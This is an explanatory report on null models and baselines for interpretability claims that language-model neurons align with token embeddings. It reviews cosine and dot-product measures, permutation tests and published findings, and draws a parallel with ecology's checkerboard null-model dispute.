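# Choosing null models for claims that neurons align with token embeddings

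## What does it mean for a neuron to align with a token embedding?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, and one of its methods is to compare neurons with tokens. A neuron in a language model has a vector of weights, and a token, which is a word or a piece of a word, has an embedding, which is a vector of the same length. The two are aligned if they point in nearly the same direction, and a researcher may then conclude that the neuron responds to that token or makes the model more likely to produce it. This sense of alignment is unrelated to the alignment of AI systems with human intentions. The comparison takes less compute than most interpretability methods because it uses only the model's weights and doesn't require running the model on text. It does need a baseline, because among thousands of neurons and tens of thousands of tokens, some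 pairs will point in similar directions by chance.

### The residual stream and the neuron

Nearly all language models today are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2) and looks up a vector of d numbers, the token embedding, for each one. In the smallest GPT-2, d is 768. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Attention layers move information between positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector per token, turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are converted to probabilities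 for the next token.

Layers read from the residual stream and write to it through matrices. If the stream is rotated together with every matrix that touches it, the model behaves as before, so Elhage and colleagues conclude that the stream has no privileged basis. The architecture therefore gives no single coordinate of a weight vector a meaning in advance. Rotation preserves the angles between vectors, which is why it makes sense to compare a neuron's weights with a token embedding.

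A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. In the GPT-2 models that Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied, it takes the normalised residual-stream vector x and computes an activation

a = σ(w_in · x + b),

where w_in is the neuron's input weight vector, b is a constant, and σ is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into values near zero. The neuron then adds a × w_out to the stream, where w_out is its output weight vector. GPT2-medium has 4,096 neurons in each of its 24 layers and a stream of only 1,024 dimensions. Four thousand vectors cannot all stand at right angles to one another in a space of that size, so some resemblance between directions is unavoidable.

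Recent model families such as Llama, OLMo and Gemma use gated MLP layers, in which each neuron has a third vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write the activation of such a neuron as

a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x),

with Swish a function of much the same shape as σ above. Roughly, the gate vector governs whether the neuron fires and w_in governs the sign. If one flips the signs of both w_in and w_out, the changes cancel and the neuron does exactly what it did before. A cosine of +0.4 between w_out and the vector for "cat" thus leaves open whether the neuron promotes "cat" or suppresses it, and for w_in and w_out in gated models absolute values are the safer measure. Gerstner and Schütze also found many neurons whose gate and input vectors are nearly orthogonal and yet seem to represent the same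 concept, so a low cosine is poor evidence that two vectors have unrelated meanings.

### One token matrix or two

Some models use a single matrix for embedding and unembedding, which is called weight tying. GPT-2 and Gemma do this. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 use separate matrices, while Qwen3 ties them in models of up to 4 billion parameters and separates them from 8 billion upwards. Tying remains common in small models, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as examples.

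It matters a good deal whether a token embedding comes from the input or the output matrix. Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's input and output vectors in two models with separate matrices. The mean cosine was 0.012 in OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B. The best-fitting linear map between the two matrices raised the OLMo figure only to 0.574. They also found that a tied matrix resembles the output matrix more than the input matrix. After a linear fit, the matrix from the tied version of OLMo-1B had a mean cosine of 0.719 with the separate output matrix and 0.525 with the separate input matrix. So in a tied model, a neuron that matches "the token embedding" probably matches a vector that training shaped mostly for prediction.

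Elhage and colleagues point out that the direct path from the embedding to the unembedding helps predict which token follows which. The embedding of "Barack" should therefore have a large dot product with the unembedding of "Obama", so the unembedding is not simply the reverse of the embedding.

A gated neuron has three weight vectors (gate, input and output), and in an untied model each can be compared with either the embedding or the unembedding matrix, so "this neuron aligns with *cat*" can mean six different things. Two kinds of comparison have a fairly clear mechanical meaning. In the first layers, the residual stream still consists largely of the token's own embedding, so a neuron whose input or gate weights match that embedding should respond to the token. In the last layers, little processing remains before the final scores, so the match between a neuron's output weights and a token's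 unembedding gives the neuron's direct effect on the prediction. Both interpretations are weaker in the layers between. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) accordingly used middle-to-late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which is untied, but an early and a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, arguing that its tied matrix makes the comparison geometrically valid there.

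### Dot product, cosine and vocabulary projection

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Dividing it by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for right angles, to 1 for the same direction. The vocabulary projection of a weight vector is the list of its dot products, or cosines, with every token's unembedding vector. In GPT-2, this list has 50,257 numbers for each neuron. Researchers commonly print the tokens at the top of the list and look for a pattern.

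For example, suppose a model has three dimensions and a vocabulary of three tokens, and one of its neurons has output weights w = (2, 1, 2), whose length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The vector for *cat* is (2, 2, 1), also of length 3. Its dot product with w is 2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 8, so its cosine with w is 8 / (3 × 3) ≈ 0.89. The last three columns of the table repeat the calculation after subtracting the mean token vector, (1, 4, 1), from each token's vector.

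| Token | Vector | Dot product | Cosine | Centred vector | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 2, 1) | 8 | 0.89 | (1, −2, 0) | 0 | 0.00 |
| the | (2, 6, 3) | 16 | 0.76 | (1, 2, 2) | 8 | 0.89 |
| run | (−1, 4, −1) | 0 | 0.00 | (−2, 0, −2) | −8 | −0.94 |

Before centring, the nearest token is *cat* by cosine but *the* by dot product, since the vector for *the* is more than twice as long. After centring, both measures pick *the*, and *cat* is orthogonal to the neuron. Cosines of this size are common in three dimensions but would be remarkable in a thousand, where random directions are nearly orthogonal. The largest cosine that would arise by chance among 50,257 tokens depends on the dimension d and on how the token vectors are spread.

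### Preparing the weights

Centring the unembedding does not change the model's predictions. It subtracts the same amount (8 in the example) from every token's score, and softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting the same amount also keeps the dot products in the same order, but centring can completely reorder the cosines, as the table shows.

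A second step accounts for the normalisation before every layer. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the d coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and multiplies each coordinate by its own gain, which is fixed in training. The input weights are therefore applied to a rescaled copy of the stream. Gurnee and colleagues fold the gain into the weights by multiplying each entry of w_in by the gain of that coordinate, which leaves the computation the same and puts neuron and embedding in the same coordinates. If (2, 1, 2) were an input vector and the gains were (0.5, 2, 0.5), the effective vector would be (1, 2, 1). Its cosines with the uncentred vectors for *cat* and *the* would be 0.95 and 0.99, where the raw weights gave 0.89 and 0.76, so the nearest token would change from *cat* to *the*. On the output side, the gain of the final normalisation should be folded into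 the unembedding in the same way.

Gurnee and colleagues also subtract from each weight vector the mean of its coordinates, because LayerNorm removes that component whenever a layer reads from the stream. This justification doesn't apply to Llama models, which use RMSNorm and so don't subtract the mean. They take all these steps to remove components that make no difference to the model, so that cosines average zero.

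Many researchers leave this work to software. TransformerLens, an open-source library for inspecting language models, used to fold and centre the weights by default. Since version 3.0, released in April 2026, its new loader keeps the raw weights unless the user requests the old processing (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). The migration guide calls this the biggest behavioural change in the release, and *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that raw weights give wrong attributions when one projects internal states onto the vocabulary. Researchers who switch to the new loader without requesting the old processing can therefore get different nearest tokens for the same neuron.

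Neither the dot product nor the cosine is a neutral measure of alignment. The dot product measures the neuron's effect on a token's score, but tokens with long vectors get large values from almost any neuron, and vector length is related to token frequency. In an early checkpoint of OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues found that the length of output vectors rises with a token's frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then falls. Avrahamy and colleagues had to mask "glitch tokens", which are barely trained, because their search kept landing on these tokens' extremely long or short vectors. The cosine removes length from the comparison, but it treats a vector that matters little to the model's predictions like any other.

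### Four different claims

Reports of alignment tend to run together four claims that need different evidence.

The narrowest claim is that one neuron is close to one token. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) reports a related result, that the input weights of neuron 1844 in GPT-2's first layer have a cosine of 0.69 with a sum of word embeddings. A greedy search built the sum by ranking centred word vectors by their similarity to the neuron and adding those that raised the cosine. The cosine is high, but a search with that much freedom would also find a sum somewhat similar to a random vector, so a fair baseline has to put random vectors through the same search.

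A claim about a whole layer is that the layer contains more aligned neurons than chance would produce. The evidence is one number per layer, such as the count of neurons whose highest cosine similarity with a token embedding exceeds 0.3. The claim can be true even if nobody can rule out luck for any particular neuron.

Then there is the claim that a neuron's nearest tokens share a meaning. Gurnee and colleagues show a neuron in GPT2-medium that raises the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, that is, of years, and another that lowers the scores of tokens with an opening parenthesis. To find such cases automatically they labelled tokens by some property and computed how much of the variance in the neuron's values the label explains,

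1 − [(1 − β)σ₀² + βσ₁²] / σ²,

where β is the fraction of tokens with the property, σ₀² and σ₁² are the variances among tokens without it and with it, and σ² is the variance overall. A neuron can score well on this with a modest cosine for each of three hundred years, and a neuron very close to one token may have no related neighbours at all. Shared meaning can also come from the tokens alone. If the vectors for 1970 and 1971 lie close together, any direction near one of them is near the other. And they had several hundred such labels to try, so a baseline has to take the best of several hundred as well.

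To claim that neurons are closer to tokens than other directions in the same layer is to claim that individual neurons are special. Any weighted mixture of a layer's neurons is also a direction in that layer. If the mixtures lie as close to tokens as the neurons do, the layer may contain a lot of token information, but that information isn't specific to individual neurons. Gurnee and colleagues made a similar comparison using activations instead of weights. For each neuron in GPT2-medium, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in models that differed only in their random initialization. They then did the same with random mixtures of those models' neurons and subtracted the second correlation from the first. The difference exceeded 0.5 for 1,253 of 98,304 neurons.

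### Null models and p-values

All four claims need some account of what chance would produce, and a null model supplies it. A null model is a procedure that generates artificial data in which chosen features of the real data stay as they are and the feature under test is random. The test statistic is a number that the researcher computes in the same way on the real data and on the artificial data. For the layer claim, one might count the neurons with a cosine above 0.3, replace every neuron with a random direction, count again, and repeat this B times. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which takes its title from a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, recommends turning the counts into a Monte Carlo p-value:

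p = (1 + number of null values at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1).

Suppose the real layer has 40 close neurons. If none of 20 random layers reaches 40, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, the lowest value possible with 20 draws. If only one of them does, with 43, p doubles to about 0.095. With 100 draws, the lowest possible p is about 0.0099.

The added 1 counts the real data. If the null model is true, the real value is one more draw from the same source and is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so it comes first with probability 1/(B + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula is exact for shuffled data, including that no two shuffles produce the same rearrangement and none reproduces the original. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that the formula is slightly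 conservative when shuffles can repeat.

Leaving out the 1 can produce a p-value of exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, where about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero without any real effect, and those p-values would stay at zero under any correction for multiple testing. Similarly, if all 98,304 neurons of GPT2-medium are tested separately with 1,000 draws each, about 98 will exceed every draw by chance. With the 1 included, a Bonferroni correction (0.05 divided by the number of tests) would require nearly two million draws per neuron before any neuron could pass. A single count for one layer can reach 0.05 with 19 draws, which is a practical reason to prefer claims about layers to claims about single neurons.

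A small p-value is evidence only against the null model used, because a null model tests only what it randomises. Suppose that all token vectors lean to one side, as the three in the table do, and that a layer's neurons lean the same way for some reason unrelated to any particular token. Under the isotropic null, random directions are equally likely to point anywhere, so they have no lean, and the real neurons will easily align better with the token vectors. The p-value will be correct, but it rejects only the idea that the neurons point in all directions alike. Testing whether neurons pick out individual tokens requires a null model that keeps the lean and randomises the rest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that fully random weights, random rotations, partly trained models and shuffled labels answer different questions, and asks researchers to report which one they used.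 Centring the token vectors removes their common lean before any test begins, so researchers have to choose the preparation and the null model together, and apply the same preparation to both the real and the artificial weights.

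## What has been claimed about neurons and tokens, and against which baselines?

Researchers have compared the match between neurons and tokens with a random guess from the vocabulary, with other neurons in the same model, or with cutoffs they chose themselves, and sometimes they have used no baseline. The results up to 2024 are now dated because they mostly come from models without gated neurons, but those studies introduced methods that are still in use.

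### Early work: neurons as key-value memories

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020) describes each MLP neuron as a small memory. The neuron's input weights are a key that matches certain texts, and its output weights are a value that it adds to the residual stream when the key matches. If this is right, the output weights should favour the words that tend to follow the matching texts.

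Geva and colleagues compared neurons' output weights with the text that activates them in a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they found the training passage that activated it most and noted the next word. They then projected the neuron's output weights onto the vocabulary and took the top word. The agreement rate is the share of neurons for which these two words match. It was close to zero in layers 1 to 10 and rose to 3.5% in the layers above. A random guess from the vocabulary of about 270,000 words would be right 0.0004% of the time, so they described the result as orders of magnitude above chance.

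The near-zero rate in the lower layers doesn't show that those neurons do nothing, because the projection assumes that every layer uses the same space as the output matrix. Geva and colleagues themselves called this assumption naive and suggested that the lower layers may work in a different space.

They also asked graduate students to look for patterns in the top 25 triggers of 160 neurons. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. A pattern had to occur in at least three of the 25 texts, which would be unlikely in a random sample. But these texts were selected from roughly a hundred million candidates as the best matches to one direction, and the best matches to any direction will tend to resemble one another. The students weren't shown triggers for random directions, so we don't know how often they would have found patterns in those.

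### Correcting for word frequency

One over the vocabulary size is too easy a baseline for the agreement rate. Let p(v) be the share of a layer's neurons whose top word is v, and q(v) the share of top triggers that continue with v. If a neuron's output weights had nothing to do with its input weights, the expected agreement rate would be

Σ p(v) q(v), summed over all words v.

The match rate expected by chance equals one over the vocabulary size if either p or q is uniform. Word frequencies in text are far from uniform, so q is probably concentrated on words like "the" and "of". If p also favors those words, many matches will occur by chance.

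There are two reasons to expect p to be skewed that way. First, ranking by dot product favours tokens with long vectors, and length is related to frequency. Second, the model's output layer is an adaptive softmax, which sorts words into groups by frequency. It multiplies a rare word's probability within its group by the probability of the group, which favours frequent words.

A permutation would correct for this by keeping each neuron's top word, shuffling the next words among the neurons of the same layer, and counting the matches again. Only the pairing changes, so "the" appears as often in each list as before. If 400 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer have "the" as their top word and 250 top triggers continue with "the", the shuffled data will contain about 400 × 250 / 4,096 ≈ 24 matches on that word alone, whereas the uniform baseline predicts 0.015 matches for the whole layer.

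Geva and colleagues do not report p and q, so the following estimate is original to this report and uses approximate English word frequencies. If punctuation marks count as words, "the" makes up about 6% of running text, the comma 5%, the full stop 4%, "of" 3%, "and" 2.5%, and "in", "to" and "a" about 2% each. If both lists followed these frequencies, chance agreement would be the sum of the squared frequencies, or about 1%.

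| Assumption about the neurons' top words | Agreement by chance | The observed 3.5% is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the vocabulary | 0.0004% | about 9,000 |
| One in ten follows word frequency, the rest are spread evenly | 0.1% | 35 |
| All follow word frequency | 1% | 3.5 |

Even in the last row, 3.5% of a layer of 4,096 neurons is about 143 matches, while the shuffles would give about 41, with a standard deviation of roughly 6. The finding would probably still hold, but the factor could be much smaller than the original comparison suggests. The chance rate could also be above 1%, because the top words might favour frequent words even more than running text does, so the permutation has to be run to measure it.

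Another result in the same paper suggests that frequent words affect agreement. When at least one neuron's top word matched its whole layer's prediction, 60% of the target words were common stop words such as "the" or "of". This is a different kind of agreement, but the same words would inflate both.

Geva and colleagues also took the 100 neurons whose projections gave the highest probability to a single word, and looked at the top 50 triggers of each. For 46 of the neurons, at least one trigger was followed by the neuron's top word. By chance, at least one of 50 triggers would match about 95% of the time if the top word is "the", but only 2.5% of the time if it makes up one in 2,000 words of text. How the result of 46 compares with chance therefore depends on the neurons' top words.

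Some of the examples are hard to explain by frequency. A neuron in layer 15 has "part" as its top word, and 92% of its top 50 triggers continue with "part". But many of these triggers may contain the same phrase, such as "in large part", so they can't be treated as independent. A permutation should therefore move all 50 of a neuron's triggers together.

### Early work: token lists and the "an" neuron

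Later researchers often left out the trigger texts and interpreted weights directly from their top tokens. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) put their main claim in their title, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar and colleagues (2023) applied the projection to transformer parameters more generally. The test statistic in this work is often a judgement that the tokens in a list belong together. Such judgements need a blind control, in which annotators see lists from real neurons mixed with lists from random directions without knowing which is which.

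*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) recorded only whether each neuron was active, in OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired on a large and varied collection of text. Many of the others detected single tokens or short sequences of tokens. A neuron that never fires still has weights, and therefore a nearest token, so anyone who compares only weights will attribute to it a function it never performs.

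A case from 2023 combined weights with an intervention. Neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large promotes the token " an" (the leading space is part of the token). Its discoverers used a prompt about an apple tree, after which the model gave " an" a probability of 64%, and a copy of the prompt with "lemon" in place of "apple", after which it preferred " a". They ran the lemon prompt, replaced one activation with its value from the apple prompt, and computed

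(patched − lemon) / (apple − lemon),

where each term is the score of " an" minus the score of " a". This procedure is called activation patching. Patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the difference, and patching the whole MLP layer recovered 49%, so the other neurons in the layer contributed nothing on balance.

They then defined the congruence of a neuron with a token as the dot product of the neuron's output weights and the token's embedding, which in GPT-2 is also its unembedding. Neuron 892 has a higher congruence with " an" than with any other token, and " an" has a higher congruence with neuron 892 than with any other neuron. The baseline is the rest of the model. This is stricter than a uniform guess in one respect, because a token with a long vector will have high dot products with many neurons, and one neuron will rarely stand out.

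However, a neuron and a token being each other's best match is weak evidence by itself. In a table of independent random numbers with n rows and m columns, the expected number of entries that are the largest in both their row and their column is nm / (n + m − 1). GPT-2 Large has 184,320 neurons and 50,257 tokens, so random dot products would produce about 39,000 such pairs. The margin over other neurons is more informative, and neuron 892's congruence with " an" was far higher than any other neuron's.

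The researchers searched the model for other pairs that were mutually exclusive in this way, and the highest-scoring pair was neuron 4142 in layer 33 with the token "i". For the top five pairs, they found a strong correlation between the neuron's activation and the prediction of its token. They did not test a comparison group of pairs with small margins. One neuron from their earlier, looser search gives some idea of what such a group might show. It matched " though", but its activation followed the prediction of that token much less closely, because it also promoted " however".

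The patching result also comes from one pair of prompts. A broader test on about 10 million tokens of varied text supports it. The model predicted " an" more often as the neuron's activation rose, until " an" was always the top prediction. But congruence measures only the effect per unit of activation, so a neuron with lower congruence can contribute more to a token's score if it fires more strongly.

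### Gated models since 2025

A 2025 ranking scored each neuron in Llama-3.2-1B by the largest absolute dot product between its output weights and any token's unembedding. Of the first 20 neurons in layer 13, neuron 6 scored highest, at 0.312 for "coming", and its next-highest tokens were variants such as "Coming". Neurons with the top tokens "det", "St" and "for" scored about 0.2. Most of the others scored about 0.08 and had unrelated top tokens. Across the model, high-scoring neurons were mostly in later layers.

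The ranking has no random baseline. The neurons with unrelated top tokens give a rough idea of scores without alignment, but these overlap with the scores of neurons whose top tokens are related. Neuron 13 has "disconnected", "connection" and "connect" among its top tokens but scores only 0.087, while neuron 1 has unrelated fragments and scores 0.107. The scores also depend on the length of the output weights. If neurons in later layers have longer output weights, their dot products will be larger even if their directions are no closer to any token. A minimal control would replace each neuron's output weights with a random vector of the same length and run the same search.

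The absolute value is sensible here because the sign of a gated neuron's output weights is ambiguous. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) adds that the four sign combinations of the gate and input activations sometimes do quite different things.

In their 2025 paper on gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze computed the cosine between each neuron's input and output weights in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. A high positive cosine means the neuron writes roughly the direction it reads, which they call enrichment. A high negative cosine means it writes roughly the opposite direction, which they call depletion. In all 12 models, the median cosine was positive in early-middle layers and negative near the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of all neurons wrote in a direction similar to their gate or input weights, and up to half did so in layers 7 to 11.

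They counted a cosine as clearly different from zero if its absolute value was above 0.5, which they describe as a relatively permissive cutoff. It is very strict for random directions in thousands of dimensions, so chance can't explain the 25%. But a fixed cutoff doesn't control for components that all neurons in a layer share. If the input and output weights lean the same way, even one neuron's input weights and another's output weights will have a positive cosine. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. In the model Phi-2, the average state of the residual stream acts as a common reference for the neurons' firing thresholds. The baseline in that paper is an untrained copy of the model.

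Comparing real pairs with mismatched ones controls for shared components. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) reports that Gerstner and colleagues make this comparison in a 2026 follow-up on "weakening neurons".

Gerstner and Schütze also inspected top tokens, where the freedom to choose among comparisons matters more. A gated neuron can be compared with the tokens of an untied model in six ways, which gives twelve token lists when both signs are counted. In OLMo-7B, a layer 4 neuron that fires on "Italy" has "Italy" or "Rome" near the top of several lists, though they found this with the input embeddings. For another neuron that fires on "Vietnam", they report the word in only one list. They present these cases as informal. A permutation test could check them by pairing each neuron's twelve lists with the name that activates a different neuron and counting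 how often that name appears.

Their counts of neuron types have a similar limitation. For OLMo-7B, they adapted the category of "partition" neurons, which promote one set of tokens and suppress another, and chose the cutoff so that exactly 1,000 neurons would qualify. That count therefore can't be evidence that such neurons are common.

Two other recent comparisons use neither a cutoff nor a chance baseline. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained separately to break activations into more interpretable parts. Near-equality between the two doesn't show how interpretable random directions would look. Avrahamy and colleagues search for directions with heavy-tailed vocabulary projections, and that search needs its own baseline.

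### Testing the pairing of input and output weights

Oh and colleagues tested whether the pairing of input and output weights matters. They kept all the vectors in a layer but randomly reassigned the output vectors to input vectors 999 times. This applies to weights the same idea as shuffling the next words in the key-value study.

A square matrix J describes how the layer's output changes when its input changes slightly. Their statistic is the cosine between J and its transpose, which ranges from −1 to 1. It is high if the layer tends to write along the directions that it reads, whether with the same or the opposite sign. In every training run, the real pairing scored higher than all 999 randomly sampled pairings, which gives p = 0.001, the lowest value possible with that many samples. Untrained models scored within the range of their random pairings.

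This baseline preserves the length of every vector and any shared tendency to point in one direction, so neither can explain the result by itself. It does not test whether any neuron is close to a token. To test that, Oh and colleagues measured how far each neuron moved the next-token scores in a 405-million-parameter model they had trained. One neuron in twelve moved the scores by more than a quarter of the gap between the two highest, and five in six of these neurons were in the last quarter of the layers. They conclude that the vocabulary projection describes only the one in twelve, since most of the others act mainly through later layers. The fraction depends on the threshold, but the concentration near the output is consistent with the rise in agreement that Geva and colleagues found in upper layers.

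The results also complicate the idea of enrichment. In the same model, 83% of neurons wrote against the direction they responded to. That model has no gates, so this result doesn't directly contradict the positive cosines in gated models. But in the first layers of OLMo-1B, which is gated, Oh and colleagues found that the strongest neurons seem to amplify their input when judged by raw weights, while the layer's measured response does not support this. A closed gate can make the activation slightly negative, which reverses the sign of the neuron's output. A cosine between input and output weights may therefore be far above chance and still misrepresent what the neuron does.

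### Interventions with random neurons as the control

Several 2026 results combine weights or tokens with ablation (switching neurons off). *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) revisits the choice of "an". On most such prompts, the model largely keeps its prediction when all 86,016 MLP neurons in six layers are ablated except for six neurons and four others that are always active. Ablating the six changes the predictions substantially, while ablating six random neurons changes almost nothing.

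Six random neurons are an easy control to beat, because most neurons contribute little to any given prediction. A harder control would use neurons that are about as active on the same prompts and have output weight vectors of similar length. Keeping only the six selected neurons is the more convincing test, because few sets of six from the 86,016 neurons would be expected to pass.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranks neurons by how strongly their weights connect to five induction heads, attention heads that help the model continue a repeated sequence. In GPT-2, ablating the top 1,000 neurons removed 19.5% of the benefit the model gets from repetition. Ablating five random sets, each with the same number of neurons from each layer as the top 1,000, removed a median of 0.1% and at most 0.9%. Five sets can't give a p-value below 1/6, but the gap is so wide that more sets would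 be unlikely to close it. The random sets weren't matched on the length of the output weights, so some of the difference may come from removing neurons with unusually large output weights.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examines neuron 2002 in layer 10, whose output weights decode to "around". When the authors added a vector to the residual stream at layer 8, in the direction of the neuron's input weights, "around" rose from rank 1,116 to rank 32. With the neuron ablated, the same addition moved it only from 981 to 869. Across twelve neurons, an average of 86% of the effect passed through the neuron itself. The ablation control provides good evidence that the decoded token reflects what the neuron does, but it does not estimate how many neurons decode to a clear token.

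For some measures of similarity, even unrelated weights score well above zero. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares attention heads and derives the expected similarity of two random ones as

d_head / (d + d_head + 1) = 128 / (768 + 128 + 1) ≈ 0.1427,

where d_head is the dimension of a head. A simulation gave the same value. A similarity of 0.14 between two heads would thus be no evidence of a relationship. The formula assumes random initial weights, so it doesn't account for structure that all trained heads share.

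### The baselines compared

| Finding | Result | Baseline | Not controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues: top word matches the next word | Up to 3.5% of neurons | Uniform guess, 0.0004% | Word frequency |
| " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large, 2023 | Patching recovers 50% of the score difference | Other neurons and tokens | Choice of the best pair; one pair of prompts |
| Llama-3.2-1B ranking, 2025 | 0.312 for "coming", about 0.08 for unrelated tokens | None | Weight length; size of the vocabulary |
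| Gerstner and Schütze: similar reading and writing directions | About 25% of neurons in Llama-3.2-3B | Fixed cutoff of 0.5 | Components shared by all neurons |
| Oh and colleagues: pairing of input and output weights | Above all random pairings | 999 random pairings | Closeness to tokens, which they measured separately |
| *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*: "an" prompts | Six neurons largely preserve the prediction | Six random neurons | Activity and weight length |
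| *The Communication Map of a Transformer*: neurons connected to induction heads | 19.5% of the benefit lost | Five random sets matched by layer, median 0.1% | Weight length |
| *Through the Looking Glass*: neurons that decode to a token | 86% of the effect passes through the neuron | Ablation of the same neuron | How common such neurons are |

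## How did the choice of null model reverse findings in ecology?

Ecologists faced a similar problem decades before anyone compared neurons with tokens. They had tables showing which species live on which islands, and they wanted to know whether some species live apart because they keep each other out or just by chance. Their conclusions depended heavily on the null model. For one group of finches, two plausible-sounding null models give significant results in opposite directions.

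### Birds that never share an island

In 1975 the ecologist Jared Diamond published a study of birds on New Guinea and nearby islands, especially the Bismarck Archipelago. He proposed several "assembly rules", including that some pairs of species never coexist. For example, Mackinlay's cuckoo-dove and the bar-tailed cuckoo-dove are ecologically similar and have overlapping ranges, but no island in the archipelago has both. Diamond called this a checkerboard distribution and took it as a sign of competition.

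Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff replied in 1979 that one should first ask how many such pairs would occur without competition. The Bismarck Archipelago has at least 147 species of land birds and 50 islands, which makes 10,731 pairs of species. Two species that each live on five of the 50 islands have a 58% chance of never meeting, even if they settle independently. Connor and Simberloff therefore generated random archipelagos under three constraints, which Zhang (2020), in *The use and limitations of null-model-based hypothesis testing*, sets out:

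- Each island keeps its observed number of species.
- Each species keeps its observed number of islands.
- Each species settles only on islands whose number of species lies within the range where it actually occurs.

Many real archipelagos looked much like the random ones, and Connor and Simberloff concluded that the patterns were no basis for inferring assembly rules.

Diamond and Michael Gilpin published several objections in 1982. One was that Connor and Simberloff had tested all the birds of an archipelago together, although competition mostly occurs among species that use the same resources, so a few competing pairs would go unnoticed among thousands of irrelevant ones. Simberloff and his colleagues later accepted this point and changed their models. A more fundamental objection was that competition may already have determined how many islands each species occupies, so a null model that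 keeps those totals could still include the effects of competition.

Suppose two species could each live on the same ten islands, but competition confines the weaker one to a single island and leaves the stronger one on the other nine. Under a null model that fixes the number of islands each species occupies, they have a 1 in 10 chance of never sharing an island. That chance is too high for the pattern to count as evidence of competition, even though competition produced all of it. Fixed totals mainly hide competition that makes a species rare, because the null model treats that rarity as given. If the two species had instead split the islands five and five, the chance of never sharing one would be 1 in 252.

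Colwell and Winkler named this problem the Narcissus effect in 1984. Gotelli (2001), in *Research frontiers in null model analysis*, classifies it as a risk of false negatives, because the null model contains part of the effect it should exclude. The opposite risk, a null model that makes random data look structured, is called the Jack Horner effect.

### The checkerboard score and the swap

The data in this dispute form a matrix with a row for each species and a column for each island. A 1 means the species lives on the island, and a 0 means it doesn't. Each row total is the number of islands a species lives on, and each column total is the number of species on an island.

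| | Island 1 | Island 2 | Island 3 | Island 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Species b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Species c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Species d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

A count of pairs that never meet ignores pairs that meet only rarely. Stone and Roberts (1990), in *The checkerboard score and species distributions*, introduced a measure that includes them. Its basic unit is two species and two islands where one island has only the first species and the other has only the second. If species i and j live on r_i and r_j islands and share s of them, they form

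(r_i − s)(r_j − s)

such units. The checkerboard score is the average over all pairs of species. In the table, a and d share no island and form 2 × 2 = 4 units, as do b and c. Each of the other four pairs shares one island and forms 1 × 1 = 1 unit. The total is 12 units over six pairs, so the score is 2.00.

Researchers can generate random matrices with the same totals by repeatedly making 2-by-2 swaps. For example, species b lives on island 3 but not island 2, and species c lives on island 2 but not island 3. If they trade places, every row and column total stays the same. Then a and b share islands 1 and 2, while c and d share islands 3 and 4. Four pairs have 4 units each and two have none, so the score rises to 16/6 ≈ 2.67. Researchers choose the rows and columns at random and make many swaps before recording scores. The same procedure works for a table of neurons and their nearest tokens.

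A 4-by-4 matrix in which every row and column total is 2 has only 90 possible arrangements. Stone and Roberts generated all of them and found that 18 score 2.67 and 72 score 2.00. Even the most segregated arrangement therefore has a p-value of 18/90 = 0.2, so a matrix this small can't give a significant result however strongly its species compete.

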